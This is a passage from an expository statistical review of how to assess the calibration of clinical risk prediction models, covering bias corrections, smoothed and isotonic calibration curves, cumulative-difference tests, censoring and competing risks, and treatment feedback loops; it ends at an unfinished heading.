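All four corrections in the paper need only the estimated gap and its standard error at each patient's predicted risk, which standard smoothing software provides. The two plug-in methods treat the estimated gap as the true gap, calculate the bias from the formula above, and subtract it. The local version sets each patient's negative result to zero, while the global version does this only for the final average.

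Plug-in methods remove too little bias when the model is well calibrated. If the true gap is zero and the estimate happens to be 0.8σ, the method computes the bias as though the true gap were 0.8σ. That bias is only 0.24σ, so the corrected estimate is 0.56σ instead of zero.

The two inversion methods find the true gap that would, on average, produce the estimated one. In the example above, that gap is zero, so the correction removes the entire estimate. Local inversion finds this gap for each patient. Global inversion shrinks the error curve by a single factor k between 0 and 1, chosen so that the expected raw ICI matches the observed one. If the raw ICI is no higher than a perfectly calibrated model would produce, both k and the corrected ICI are zero.

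Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend global inversion, the correction used in the table. With 500 patients, it reduced the well-calibrated model's ICI from 1.30 to 0.67 points, while the other three methods reduced it to between 0.86 and 1.00. In simulations with a perfect model and the LOESS smoother, it removed 66% of the bias on average, against 27% for the local plug-in method. It was also the only one of the four methods to change E90 much.

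None of the methods recovers the right answer from a small sample. The corrected 0.67 is still about 70% above the corrected value with 32,000 patients. When the model was truly miscalibrated, global inversion reduced the average bias, but the typical error of individual estimates fell by only 2% with LOESS and rose by 10% with another smoother. Global inversion also tended to overcorrect when the miscalibration was moderate or large.

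In the invented table, global inversion probably corrects too much. Applied to the ten groups, it gives k ≈ 0.82 and lowers the ECE from 1.2 to about 1.0 points, but the average gap cannot be smaller than the overall overprediction, which is estimated at 1.2 points. The methods also assume that the smoothed curve is unbiased, which is least likely near the lowest and highest predicted risks.

Authors usually bootstrap confidence intervals for the integrated calibration index (ICI), but every resampled ICI is positive, so the interval can never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Applying global inversion within each resample allows some values to be exactly zero. Nobody has yet established whether the resulting intervals have the right coverage.

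### Comparing groups of unequal size

The bias matters most when researchers compare calibration between groups of patients, for example to check whether a model is fair to ethnic minorities. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a study in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest. The noise in the ICI is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients. If one group is ten times the size of another and their risks are similar, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ICI about three times as high in the smaller group.

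In the GUSTO-I results, the well-calibrated model has an expected raw ICI of 1.30 points in a sample of 500 patients and 0.48 in a sample of 8,000. A hospital that tested it in a minority group of 500 and a majority group of 8,000 might therefore conclude that it was nearly three times as inaccurate for the minority, even if it worked equally well in both. The correction reduces the expected ICIs to 0.67 and 0.33, but the smaller group's is still about twice as large.

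An analyst can avoid much of this by drawing many random samples of 500 from the majority group and calculating the ICI in each. If the two groups have similar predicted risks and the minority group's ICI falls within the usual range of those samples, the data provide no evidence of a difference. That would not show that the model is fair. Small groups also tend to be scarce in the data used to build a model, so it may be worse for them, and 500 patients with about 35 deaths are too few to rule that out.

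## Calibration curves drawn without fixed groups

Smoothing, isotonic regression and cumulative plots all use individual patients, sorted by predicted risk, so the analyst does not have to choose group boundaries. Each method still involves a choice or an assumption, which matters most where there are few patients.

### Smoothed curves

Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, trace the smoothed calibration plot to the statistician John Copas, who proposed it in 1983. The analyst regresses the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none) on predicted risk, using a method that lets the relation bend. The most common one is loess, a form of locally weighted regression. To estimate the event rate at a predicted risk of 25%, the software takes these steps:

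1. Select the patients whose predicted risks are closest to 25%. The span sets how many. A span of 0.75, the default in R, selects the nearest 75% of all patients.
2. Give each selected patient the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is the distance between the patient's predicted risk and 25%, and D is the largest such distance among the selected patients.
3. Fit a line or a gentle curve to these patients' outcomes by weighted least squares.
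4. Read off the height of the fitted line at 25%.

The software repeats this at every predicted risk and joins the heights.

In the invented data, a span of 0.75 means that 3,750 of the 5,000 patients contribute to each point on the curve. At a predicted risk of 1%, those patients have risks from 0 to about 7%. At 25%, their risks go down to about 1.5%, and a patient at 11% counts about half as much as one at 25%. The curve could therefore miss a sharp bend among the high-risk patients.

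A smaller span follows local bends more closely but also follows more noise, as narrower groups do. Austin and Steyerberg tried spans of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on simulated data and settled on 0.75. Curves varied less from one dataset to the next with wider spans, although the span mattered less with 10,000 patients than with 500. But the models in this comparison were correct, so the true calibration curve was the diagonal, which heavy smoothing does not distort. The comparison therefore could not show how much a wide span distorts a curve that bends.

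R also has an older function, `lowess`, which by default runs extra rounds that give outliers less weight. When an event is uncommon, the function treats the patients who had it as outliers. Setting `iter=0` turns off these extra rounds.

Restricted cubic splines are the main alternative to loess. They extend the regression that gives the calibration slope by adding terms that let the line bend. With four knots, the equation is

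ln(odds of the event) = c + b₁L + b₂f₂(L) + b₃f₃(L),

where L is the model's log-odds and f₂ and f₃ are fixed curved functions of L. The knots are the values of L at which one cubic piece joins the next, and more knots allow more bends. If b₂ and b₃ are zero, the equation is the ordinary calibration slope regression. A common default puts four knots at the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles. Beyond the outermost knots the curve is straight on the log-odds scale, so in the invented data it could not bend among the 250 patients at highest risk. A spline curve fitted this way always stays between 0% and 100%, whereas a loess curve can go outside that range.

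The analyst can also let the software choose the amount of smoothing. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* uses goodness of fit to make this choice for both loess and splines. In its simulations of patients grouped by hospital, two spline-based methods gave the best estimates of the curve for an average hospital, but every method's prediction intervals had poor coverage.

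Smoothed curves are least reliable at their ends, where the usual smoothers can be biased as well as imprecise, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues note. At the highest predicted risk, all the neighbouring patients have lower predictions, so loess takes its estimate from the end of its fitted line. For a straight line through evenly spread patients, the standard error at the end is twice that in the middle. High-risk patients also tend to be few, so one or two outcomes can swing the curve.

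In an example from the CalibrationCurves manual with 500 simulated patients, the loess curve estimates an observed risk of 5.0% at the lowest predicted risk, 0.6%. The 95% interval runs from 0% to 17.7%, so the apparent underprediction could easily be noise. It helps to draw the interval as a band and to stop the curve where there are few patients, for example at the 1st and 99th percentiles of predicted risk.

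### Loess and deciles in simulated data

Austin and Steyerberg also tested whether a loess curve shows more than a decile plot. They generated outcomes from known formulas, then fitted logistic models that left out part of the formula, such as the square of a predictor. For each situation they simulated 500 datasets at each of three sizes (500, 1,000 and 10,000 patients). They drew a loess curve for every dataset, grouped the same patients into deciles, and averaged the results.

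On average, the loess curves and decile points agreed, but the decile points varied more from one dataset to another. Part of the reason is that loess smoothed more heavily, using 75% of the patients for each estimate, while each decile point used only 10%. The simulations do not show how loess would compare at a span of 0.10.

When the model left out a squared term, the average loess curve revealed the mistake in four of five scenarios, all but the mildest. In one of those four, the wrong model and the correct one both had a c-statistic of 0.881, so comparing their discrimination would not have revealed the mistake.

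The curves did not show that the model had left out a yes/no predictor and its interaction with another variable, even with 10,000 patients. In the strongest scenario, this omission lowered the c-statistic from 0.802 to 0.691, but the average curve stayed close to the diagonal. A model can be moderately calibrated without being strongly calibrated, so this is not a weakness of loess.

In other simulations, Austin and Steyerberg imitated external validation, using a heart failure model with 11 predictors. When they checked overfitted models on the data used to build them, the curves looked good even with only three events per predictor. In new patients, the curves showed clear miscalibration even with 13 events per predictor. When the true differences between patients were 60% or 70% as large as the model predicted on the log-odds scale, the curves showed the miscalibration well, but at 90%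 it was very difficult to detect by eye.

The curves varied most at the highest predicted risks. They were steadier in larger samples, when the model discriminated better, and when the event rate was closer to 50%. With a 1% event rate and 500 or 1,000 patients (five or ten events), it was hard to judge calibration at all. Austin and Steyerberg acknowledge that reading the plot is partly subjective, because people disagree about how far a curve must depart from the diagonal to matter.

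### Isotonic regression and the CORP diagram

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true event rate never falls as predicted risk rises, so it needs no choice of span or knots. It finds the non-decreasing set of estimated rates that is closest to the outcomes in squared error. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by merging neighbouring patients whenever their rates are in the wrong order.

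Suppose ten patients, sorted from lowest to highest predicted risk, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Each starts as a group of one, and the algorithm works from left to right:

1. Patients 1 and 2 both have a rate of 0, so nothing changes.
2. Patient 3 has a rate of 1 and patient 4 a rate of 0. The rate falls, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a rate of 1/2.
3. Patient 5 has a rate of 0, which is below 1/2. Adding this patient gives a group of three with a rate of 1/3.
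4. Patient 6 has a rate of 1 and patient 7 a rate of 0, so they merge into a group with a rate of 1/2. This is above 1/3, so no further merging is needed.
5. Patients 8, 9 and 10 all have a rate of 1 and stay as they are.

The estimated rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1. If a merged group had a lower rate than the group to its left, the algorithm would merge those two as well.

Dimitriadis and colleagues plot these rates against the predicted risks and call the result a CORP diagram. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Each flat stretch of the curve is a group, and its height is the group's observed event rate. For example, in one of the Niamey rain forecasts, all probabilities from 17% to 38% formed a single group with a rate of 12.5%.

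"Optimally binned" means only that, when each patient's prediction is replaced by the observed rate in the patient's group, no other grouping whose rates never fall from left to right gives a better score. In the example, the squared errors add up to 1.17, compared with 1.60 for two groups of five with rates of 1/5 and 4/5. The result holds for every proper scoring rule, including squared error. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe.

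The grouping is optimal for the patients in the sample, but its rates are not necessarily believable. In the example, two patients have an estimated risk of 0% and three have 100%. Larger samples also produce these extreme estimates at the ends of the curve. If the patient with the highest predicted risk had the event, the curve ends at 100% regardless of what happened to the other patients.

The estimated rates also give a summary number, MCB, which is the model's mean squared error minus that of the estimated rates. If the model had given the ten patients risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, MCB would be about 0.05. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four solar flare forecasts and found MCB values from 0.006 to 0.034. Like ECE, MCB is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

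The rule against falling rates is usually reasonable. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that practitioners tend to dismiss a falling curve as an artefact. But the rule can fail, for example if a model assumes that the risk of death rises steadily with body weight. Very thin patients would get the lowest predicted risks, although many are seriously ill and their death rate is high. A loess curve could show the high rate on the left, followed by a dip. Isotonic regression would merge the thin patients with their neighbours and draw a flat line.

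The method also needs many patients when predictions are continuous. If a model gives only a few distinct risks, the typical error of the estimated rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. With continuous predictions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many.

Ordinary equal-count groups have the same limit. With m groups, the variance of each observed rate is proportional to m/n, while the squared error from treating everyone in a group alike is proportional to 1/m². Adding groups increases the variance and reduces the squared error. The best balance is at about m = n^(1/3), which is why some software uses a cube-root rule. Isotonic regression improves at the same rate without requiring a choice of m. In textbook theory, a well-tuned smoother has a faster rate, 1/n^(2/5),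 when the true curve is smooth, but a fixed span of 0.75 does not achieve it.

In simulations with 1,000 repetitions per setting, the CORP estimates had a smaller mean squared error than those from every grouping scheme Dimitriadis and colleagues tried, at every sample size. Those schemes included 5, 10 and 50 fixed groups and equal-count groups whose number grew with the sample. The simulated forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so CORP's assumption that event rates never fall as predicted risk rises was always true. The comparison did not include loess or splines. The R package reliabilitydiag draws the CORP diagram with consistency bands.

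### Cumulative plots

Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, avoids estimating an event rate at each predicted risk. The method sorts the patients, subtracts each predicted risk from the outcome, and keeps a running total:

C_k = (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the k patients at lowest risk.

The graph shows C_k against k/n, the share of patients counted so far. Each event moves the line up and each patient without one moves it down slightly. If the model is calibrated, these movements roughly balance and the line stays near zero.

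Miscalibration appears as a slope. Between any two points, the change in height divided by the share of patients equals their observed event rate minus their average predicted risk. The invented data give these values:

| Share of patients counted | Running total, in events | Height of the line | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −8 | −0.0016 | −0.3 points |
| 80% | −21 | −0.0042 | −0.9 points |
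| 90% | −30 | −0.0060 | −1.8 points |
| 100% | −60 | −0.0120 | −6.0 points |

The slope of the last stretch is the 6-point overprediction in the top decile. The height at which a stretch begins doesn't reflect calibration within it, so a level stretch indicates good calibration for the patients it covers, even if it is far below zero.

Random variation also makes the line wander, sometimes in what looks like a steady drift. Tygert therefore adds a triangle at the origin with a height equal to the standard deviation of the final total under perfect calibration. In the invented data this height is about 16 events, or 0.0032, so the line ends 3.7 triangle heights below zero. Tygert advises trusting only long, steep stretches.

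Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, attach a test to the plot. The statistic is the line's greatest distance from zero divided by the same standard deviation:

S* = max |Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)| / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

If the model is calibrated, the line behaves in large samples like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. S* then averages 1.25 and exceeds about 2.24 only 5% of the time. The invented data give an S* of about 3.7, with a p-value of 0.0004, compared with 0.11 from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on the same table. If the gaps alternate in direction, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic does not change, but S* drops to about 1.4 at the group boundaries and its p-value rises to about 0.3. The cumulative test is therefore sensitive to errors that persist over a long range of risk, but can miss errors that change direction often.

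Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also prove that if the number of patients per group stays limited as the groups get narrower, noise keeps the grouped error of a perfectly calibrated model from shrinking to zero, however large the study. The cumulative measures do shrink to zero for such a model as the study grows.

*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023) adapts the approach to clinical models and splits the test into two parts. The first uses the line's final height to test whether the total number of events is right. The second draws a straight "bridge" from the start of the line to its end and uses the line's greatest distance from that bridge to test for errors that don't show up in the total. The two parts are independent in large samples, so the method combines their p-values into one.

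A test of this method on GUSTO-I used 23,034 American patients for validation. A model built on only 500 patients predicted about the right total number of deaths (p = 0.49), but the line rose and then fell, and the bridge part of the test had p < 0.001. The model underestimated risk by 0.75 percentage points on average below a predicted risk of 23% and overestimated it by 3.5 points above that, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. A model built on all 17,796 development patients had a combined p-value of 0.28.

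In simulations, the bridge test detected miscalibration more often than S* in almost every setting, except when all the log-odds were off by the same amount. The invented model's log-odds are all off by nearly the same amount, and the bridge test's combined p-value is about 0.002 when calculated from the decile totals, against 0.0004 for S*. Both tests need a total variance, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), of about 30 or more, which for an uncommon event means slightly more than 30 expected events. With fewer events, an analyst can find the p-value by simulating outcomes from the predicted risks.

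Cumulative plots require no choice of span, knots or groups, but they assume that patients' outcomes are independent. Their main drawback is that a doctor cannot read off the observed rate for a predicted risk of 20%. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) object that cumulative quantities "lack intuition and ease of interpretation". The horizontal axis also gives every patient equal space, so the top decile of the invented data takes up only a tenth of the width. Sadatsafavi and Petkau instead space patients by the variance of their outcomes, which gives the top decile about 36% of the width. However, the slope then no longer equals the gap between observed and predicted risk in percentage points.

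### Grouped points and current guidance

Guidance on clinical risk models favours the smoothed curve. Riley and colleagues consider it essential, and *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* concludes that flexible plots are the best way to assess calibration.

Tygert thinks the choice between cumulative plots and ordinary reliability diagrams may be a matter of convenience and preference. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think cumulative plots should probably become standard, though they acknowledge that the approach is unconventional. Sadatsafavi and Petkau recommend using them alongside ordinary calibration plots. That is the most practical advice for a medical paper, since doctors need to see observed rates.

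There is still a good case for adding grouped points to a smoothed curve, as Harrell and colleagues did in the 1990s. A decile point is a count that readers can check, such as 95 events among 500 patients, and it does not depend on a smoother's settings. It also shows when the smoothing is too heavy. In the invented data, the top group's interval is 15.8% to 22.7%. If a loess curve were at 24% for that group, the analyst should try a smaller span, because the curve would be relying too much on patients at lower risk.

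The grouped points are a weaker check on the curve at the far right, beyond the top group's average predicted risk. The caption should give the smoother, its span or knots, and the number of groups, so that another analyst can redraw the plot from the same data.

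## Measuring the observed event rate when patients drop out or are treated

Researchers can find a decile's observed event rate by counting events only when they know what happened to every patient over the whole prediction period. Some patients move away or withdraw, some join the study too late to complete the period, and some die of another cause first. Researchers then have to estimate the rate, and their choice of method can move the decile's point from one side of the diagonal to the other.

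An invented group of 500 patients, separate from the table of 5,000, has an average predicted five-year risk of 21%. During the first two years, 60 of them have the event. At the end of year two, 100 of the other 440 leave the study. Of the 340 who remain, 35 have the event by the end of year five.

| Method | Calculation | Observed event rate | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all patients | 95/500 | 19.0% | 0.90 |
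| Drop the patients who left | 95/400 | 23.8% | 1.13 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1 − (440/500 × 305/340) | 21.1% | 1.00 |

The model overpredicts by the first method, underpredicts by the second and is almost exactly right by the third. The first method treats the 100 leavers as if none of them had the event later, so 19.0% is the lowest the true rate could be. The second method drops the leavers, which reduces the denominator but not the number of events, because only patients without an event can leave. Its rate is therefore too high unless the leavers had a much higher risk than those who stayed.

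### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Statisticians call patients censored when their follow-up ends before the event and before the end of the period. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each of them for as long as researchers followed them. It divides the period at every event, estimates the chance of getting through each step without the event, and multiplies the chances together:

risk = 1 − Π (1 − d_j / n_j),

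where d_j is the number of events at time j and n_j is the number of patients still under observation just before it. In the example everybody leaves at the same moment, so two steps are enough. The chance of getting through the first two years is 440/500 = 0.88, and the chance of getting through the next three is 305/340 = 0.897. Their product is 0.789, which leaves a risk of 21.1%.

This assumes that the leavers had the same later risk as the patients who stayed. At a risk of 35/340, the 100 leavers would have had about 10.3 events, bringing the total to 105.3 among 500 patients, which is again 21.1%. The assumption can't be checked from the data, because nobody saw what happened to these patients. If they were sicker and had twice the later risk, the rate would be 23.1%. If they had half the later risk, it would be 20.0%. A paper can report a range like this beside the plot.

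Analysts usually calculate a separate Kaplan–Meier rate in each risk group. Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)*, describe this as apparently the most common way to check calibration with such data. Calculating the rates separately makes the assumption easier to meet, because patients who leave have to resemble only the patients in their own group who stayed.

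Weighting can help when some kinds of patients are more likely to leave, but it corrects only for recorded characteristics. Suppose half of the 440 event-free patients smoke, but 80 of the 100 who leave do. Of the 140 smokers who stay, 21 have the event (15%), and of the 200 non-smokers who stay, 14 do (7%). Counting each remaining smoker as 220/140 ≈ 1.6 patients and each remaining non-smoker as 220/200 = 1.1 restores the original mix and raises the estimate to 21.7%.

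Dropout also makes the estimate less precise. The usual standard error comes from Greenwood's formula,

SE = (1 − risk) × √(Σ d_j / [n_j (n_j − d_j)]),

which gives 1.95 percentage points in the example, against 1.82 if researchers had followed all 500 patients. The loss depends on when patients leave as well as on how many do. Demler, Paynter and Cook (2018), in *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*, used data on 27,464 participants in the Women's Health Study, an American cohort. Follow-up ended before year ten for 36.6% of them, which sounds alarming, but before year eight for only 1.4%.

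A smoothed calibration curve needs an outcome for every patient, including those who dropped out. One solution is to give each patient a pseudo-value, which is the total number of patients times the event rate estimated from all of them, minus the number of other patients times the rate estimated without this patient. With complete follow-up, the pseudo-value is 1 for a patient who had the event and 0 for one who did not. With dropout, it takes other values, and the analyst smooths the pseudo-values in place of the observed outcomes.

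### Stretching four years to ten: the DETECT study

Kaplan–Meier cannot estimate an event rate beyond the longest follow-up. In *Cardiovascular risk algorithms in primary care*, Grammer, Dressel and colleagues (2019) compared ten heart-risk scores with ten-year event rates in 4,044 German patients from the DETECT study, but the median follow-up was 4.02 years and the longest 4.6. They extrapolated by assuming that the share of patients with an event rises linearly with time, which means multiplying a four-year rate by 2.5.

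Heart risk rises as patients age over the ten years. If the yearly risk doubles in that time, the first four years contain 32% of the ten-year events instead of 40%, so extending the four-year rate in a straight line gives only 80% of the real ten-year rate. A perfectly calibrated score would then seem to have an O:E ratio of 0.80, as bad as the model in the invented table. In a high-risk group, a straight line can instead overestimate the rate, because patients who have had a first event are no longer at risk of one. A four-year rate of 20% becomes 50% on a straight line, but 43% if the yearly risk stays constant among patients who are still event-free.

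The 2013 American calculator, which overpredicted in the studies cited earlier, agreed best with the observed rates in DETECT, and Grammer and colleagues concluded that it was the preferable score for Germany. But their observed events included bypass operations and balloon procedures to open arteries, which could account for up to 36 of the 101 events they counted for this endpoint. The calculator was not built to predict these procedures, so counting them would raise the observed rate and could hide overprediction. The straight-line assumption may have lowered the observed rate.

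The study also had few events, about ten per decile even if all 101 are included. Five of the nine scores tested had a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value below 0.05, but Grammer and colleagues used 8 degrees of freedom. For new patients, 10 degrees of freedom are appropriate, and with that change only ARRIBA, a score that German general practitioners often use, would remain clearly below 0.05. Comparing predicted and observed risk at four years would be safer, if the published model allows a four-year prediction.

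### Death from another cause

Suppose the 100 patients in the first example had died of something else at the end of year two instead of moving away. Kaplan–Meier still gives 21.1% if the analyst treats them as censored, but they can no longer have the event, so the five-year rate is exactly 95/500, or 19.0%. The crude count, which was too low when the patients had moved away, is now correct.

Statisticians call such a death a competing event. Treating it as censoring breaks the assumption behind Kaplan–Meier, because the dead no longer have any risk of the event, unlike the patients who remain. The result is the risk in an imaginary world where nobody dies of anything else, as *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains. The right tool is the cumulative incidence function, also called the Aalen–Johansen estimator:

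cumulative incidence = Σ S_j × d_j / n_j,

where S_j is the share of patients who, just before time j, have had neither the event nor a competing one. In the example this is 0.12 for the first two years plus 0.68 × 35/340 = 0.07 for the rest, or 19.0%. If 50 of the 100 had died and 50 had moved away, S would be 0.78 instead of 0.68, and the estimate would be 20.0%.

The difference is small here but can be large in older or sicker patients. In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which international guidelines recommend, on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, 2,764 of them started dialysis or had a transplant, and 3,357 died first. The Kaplan–Meier estimates of the five-year risks of kidney failure, of death and of neither added up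 to 120%.

The equation's five-year calibration looked excellent with Kaplan–Meier rates, but with cumulative incidence its O:E ratio was 0.76 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.78). In the tenth of patients at highest risk, the average prediction was 81% and the observed rate was 58%. The two-year predictions were much less affected, with a ratio of 0.94, because fewer patients had died by then.

The first plot looked good because the equation's developers had also censored patients who died, so the predicted and observed risks had the same error and it cancelled out. Ramspek and colleagues argue that the risk in a world without death usually has little clinical relevance. A nephrologist who uses the equation to plan for dialysis needs to know how many patients will live long enough to need dialysis.

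For a decile plot, the remedy is to replace each group's Kaplan–Meier rate with its cumulative incidence. Austin and colleagues also give a smoothed version, which uses a regression model for competing events and allows the curve to bend. Under STRATOS guidance, performance measures must account for competing events (van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022, *Validation of prediction models in the presence of competing risks*). However, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) report in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* that researchers still largely ignore these events when they develop risk models.

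### Tests for grouped survival data

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test needs a count of events in each group, which dropout makes incomplete. The Nam–D'Agostino test replaces the observed proportion with the Kaplan–Meier rate but keeps a variance based on all n patients, as if researchers had followed every one of them. Demler and colleagues found that a version of it for risk categories worked well without censoring but quickly became inaccurate as censoring increased. They recommend the Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino (GND) test, which uses Greenwood's variance:

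GND = Σ (KM_g − p̄_g)² / Var(KM_g),

where KM_g is the Kaplan–Meier rate in group g and p̄_g is the average predicted risk. In their simulations it coped with censoring rates of up to 50%. They compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom for G groups, in simulations where the same data served to fit the model. For new patients, the reasoning behind the Hosmer–Lemeshow test suggests G.

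The GND test can be unreliable when groups have few events. Greenwood's formula can understate the variance in small groups by as much as 25%, which would inflate a group's contribution by a third. The estimated variance also depends on the observed rate, so it is too small for a group that happens to have too few events. In the invented table, which has complete follow-up, group 1 has one event against 2.5 expected. It contributes 2.25 to the GND statistic, compared with 0.90 to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic. If a group has no events, its estimated variance is zero and the GND statistic is undefined.

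Although nobody dropped out, the GND statistic for the whole table is 20.1 (p ≈ 0.03 with 10 degrees of freedom), while the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic for the same patients is 15.6 (p = 0.11). Group 10 accounts for nearly half of the difference because its observed rate is below the predicted rate and so has a smaller variance. Group 1 accounts for almost a third.

Demler and colleagues merge any group with fewer than five events into a neighbour and reduce the degrees of freedom to match. The R package scalib warns by default when a group has fewer than five events and stops when one has fewer than two. It would therefore stop on the invented table until the analyst merged groups 1 and 2. The merged group has five events, the minimum under the rule, and the p-value stays at about 0.03.

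### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Patients often start treatment because somebody has told them their risk is high. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 20% risk of a heart attack without statins. If half of them then start taking statins, and the drugs cut their risk by a quarter, the observed rate will be 17.5%. In general,

observed rate = r × (1 − u × e),

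where r is the untreated risk, u is the share of patients who start treatment and e is the proportion by which it reduces their risk. A model that is right about untreated risk will seem to overpredict, and the more effective the treatment, the worse the model will look. Surgery that removes most of the risk can produce a very large gap.

In the invented table, group 10 had 95 events against 125 expected. If every patient in the group had started a treatment that cut the risk by a quarter, we would expect about 94 events even if the model predicted untreated risk correctly. The plot alone can't show whether treatment or an error in the model caused the gap. Treatment is a less likely explanation for the overprediction in the low-risk groups, because doctors would seldom treat those patients.

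Removing the treated patients usually biases the observed rate even more. Suppose that in a group with a predicted risk of 20%, half the patients have a true risk of 30% and half have a true risk of 10%, and doctors can tell them apart by symptoms that the model doesn't use. They treat the higher-risk half, which halves those patients' risk to 15%. The observed rate is then 12.5% in the whole group but 10% among the untreated patients, which is even further from 20%. Censoring patients on the day they start treatment causes the same problem, because the patients who leave the analysis are sicker than the ones who stay.

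How to handle treatment depends on which risk the model predicts. Many models come from data in which some patients were already being treated, so they predict risk under the usual care of that time and place. For these models, treatment in the validation data is a problem only if it differs from treatment in the original data. If a model instead predicts untreated risk, any effective treatment in the validation data is a problem.

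### When the model itself triggers treatment

A hospital's risk model can look wrong because its predictions led to treatment. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a predicted risk of 40%, and the hospital treats everyone above 30%. The treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients have the event instead of 400. The calibration plot shows a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%, and an analyst who doesn't know about the treatment will conclude that the model predicts twice the real risk.

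Recalibrating the model would lower these patients' predicted risk to 20%. Similar patients would then fall below the 30% threshold and go untreated, and 400 in every 1,000 would have the event. The next check would show underprediction, and another recalibration would raise the prediction back to 40%, so patients would be treated again. Each update would fit the latest data, but every update that lowered the prediction to 20% would lead to 200 avoidable events per 1,000 patients.

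Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns when patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent it, the model appears to overpredict, and staff may stop trusting it. They suggest measuring how often doctors follow the model's recommendations. When doctors nearly always do, apparent overprediction may be a sign of success. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, add that nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without the treatment.

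### Predictions that make themselves come true

The opposite happens when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

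As an invented example, suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second survive six months. After the hospital adopts the model, it stops giving the second group radiotherapy, and their survival falls to 25% while the first group's stays at 70%. The AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.73 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would mistake the change for an improvement.

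Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Their proofs cover a simple case. The treatment, the outcome and the one patient characteristic in the model are each yes or no. Before the model, doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, the direction of change in the AUC reveals whether the model helped:

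| Patients treated under the model | Treated before the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best prognosis | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with the best prognosis | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at highest risk | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at highest risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row shows the most familiar case, where doctors start treating high-risk patients whom nobody treated before. If the treatment works, these patients' event rate moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls, so a hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Simulations also produced harmful models whose AUC rose, some by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. Real models use many characteristics and doctors rarely treat everybody or nobody, so the table is a rough guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer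 it only for judging, after the fact, models that hospitals adopted without proper testing.

Unlike the AUC, the calibration plot does show that something has changed in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for the second group and 25% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and still calibrated after deployment, then for every group either the treatment did not change or the treatment had no effect. The prediction for a group equals its event rate under both the old policy and the new one, so the two rates must be the same. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. The result applies to models that predict risk under the old policy, and small changes could go unnoticed in a plot with few events.

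After an update, a model can look well calibrated while the policy based on it still harms patients. If the hospital recalibrates the radiotherapy model, the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours becomes 25%. Doctors continue to withhold treatment, 25% of these patients survive, and the points stay on the diagonal. This is consistent with the theorem, because the data used for the update were collected under the harmful policy, which no longer changes. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, and a rule denies ECMO to anyone below 10%. The patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0% for the next ones.

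When doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the records don't show which patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that even when a prediction doesn't change the outcome, it prevents doctors from learning whether the prediction was right.

### Remedies and what they cost

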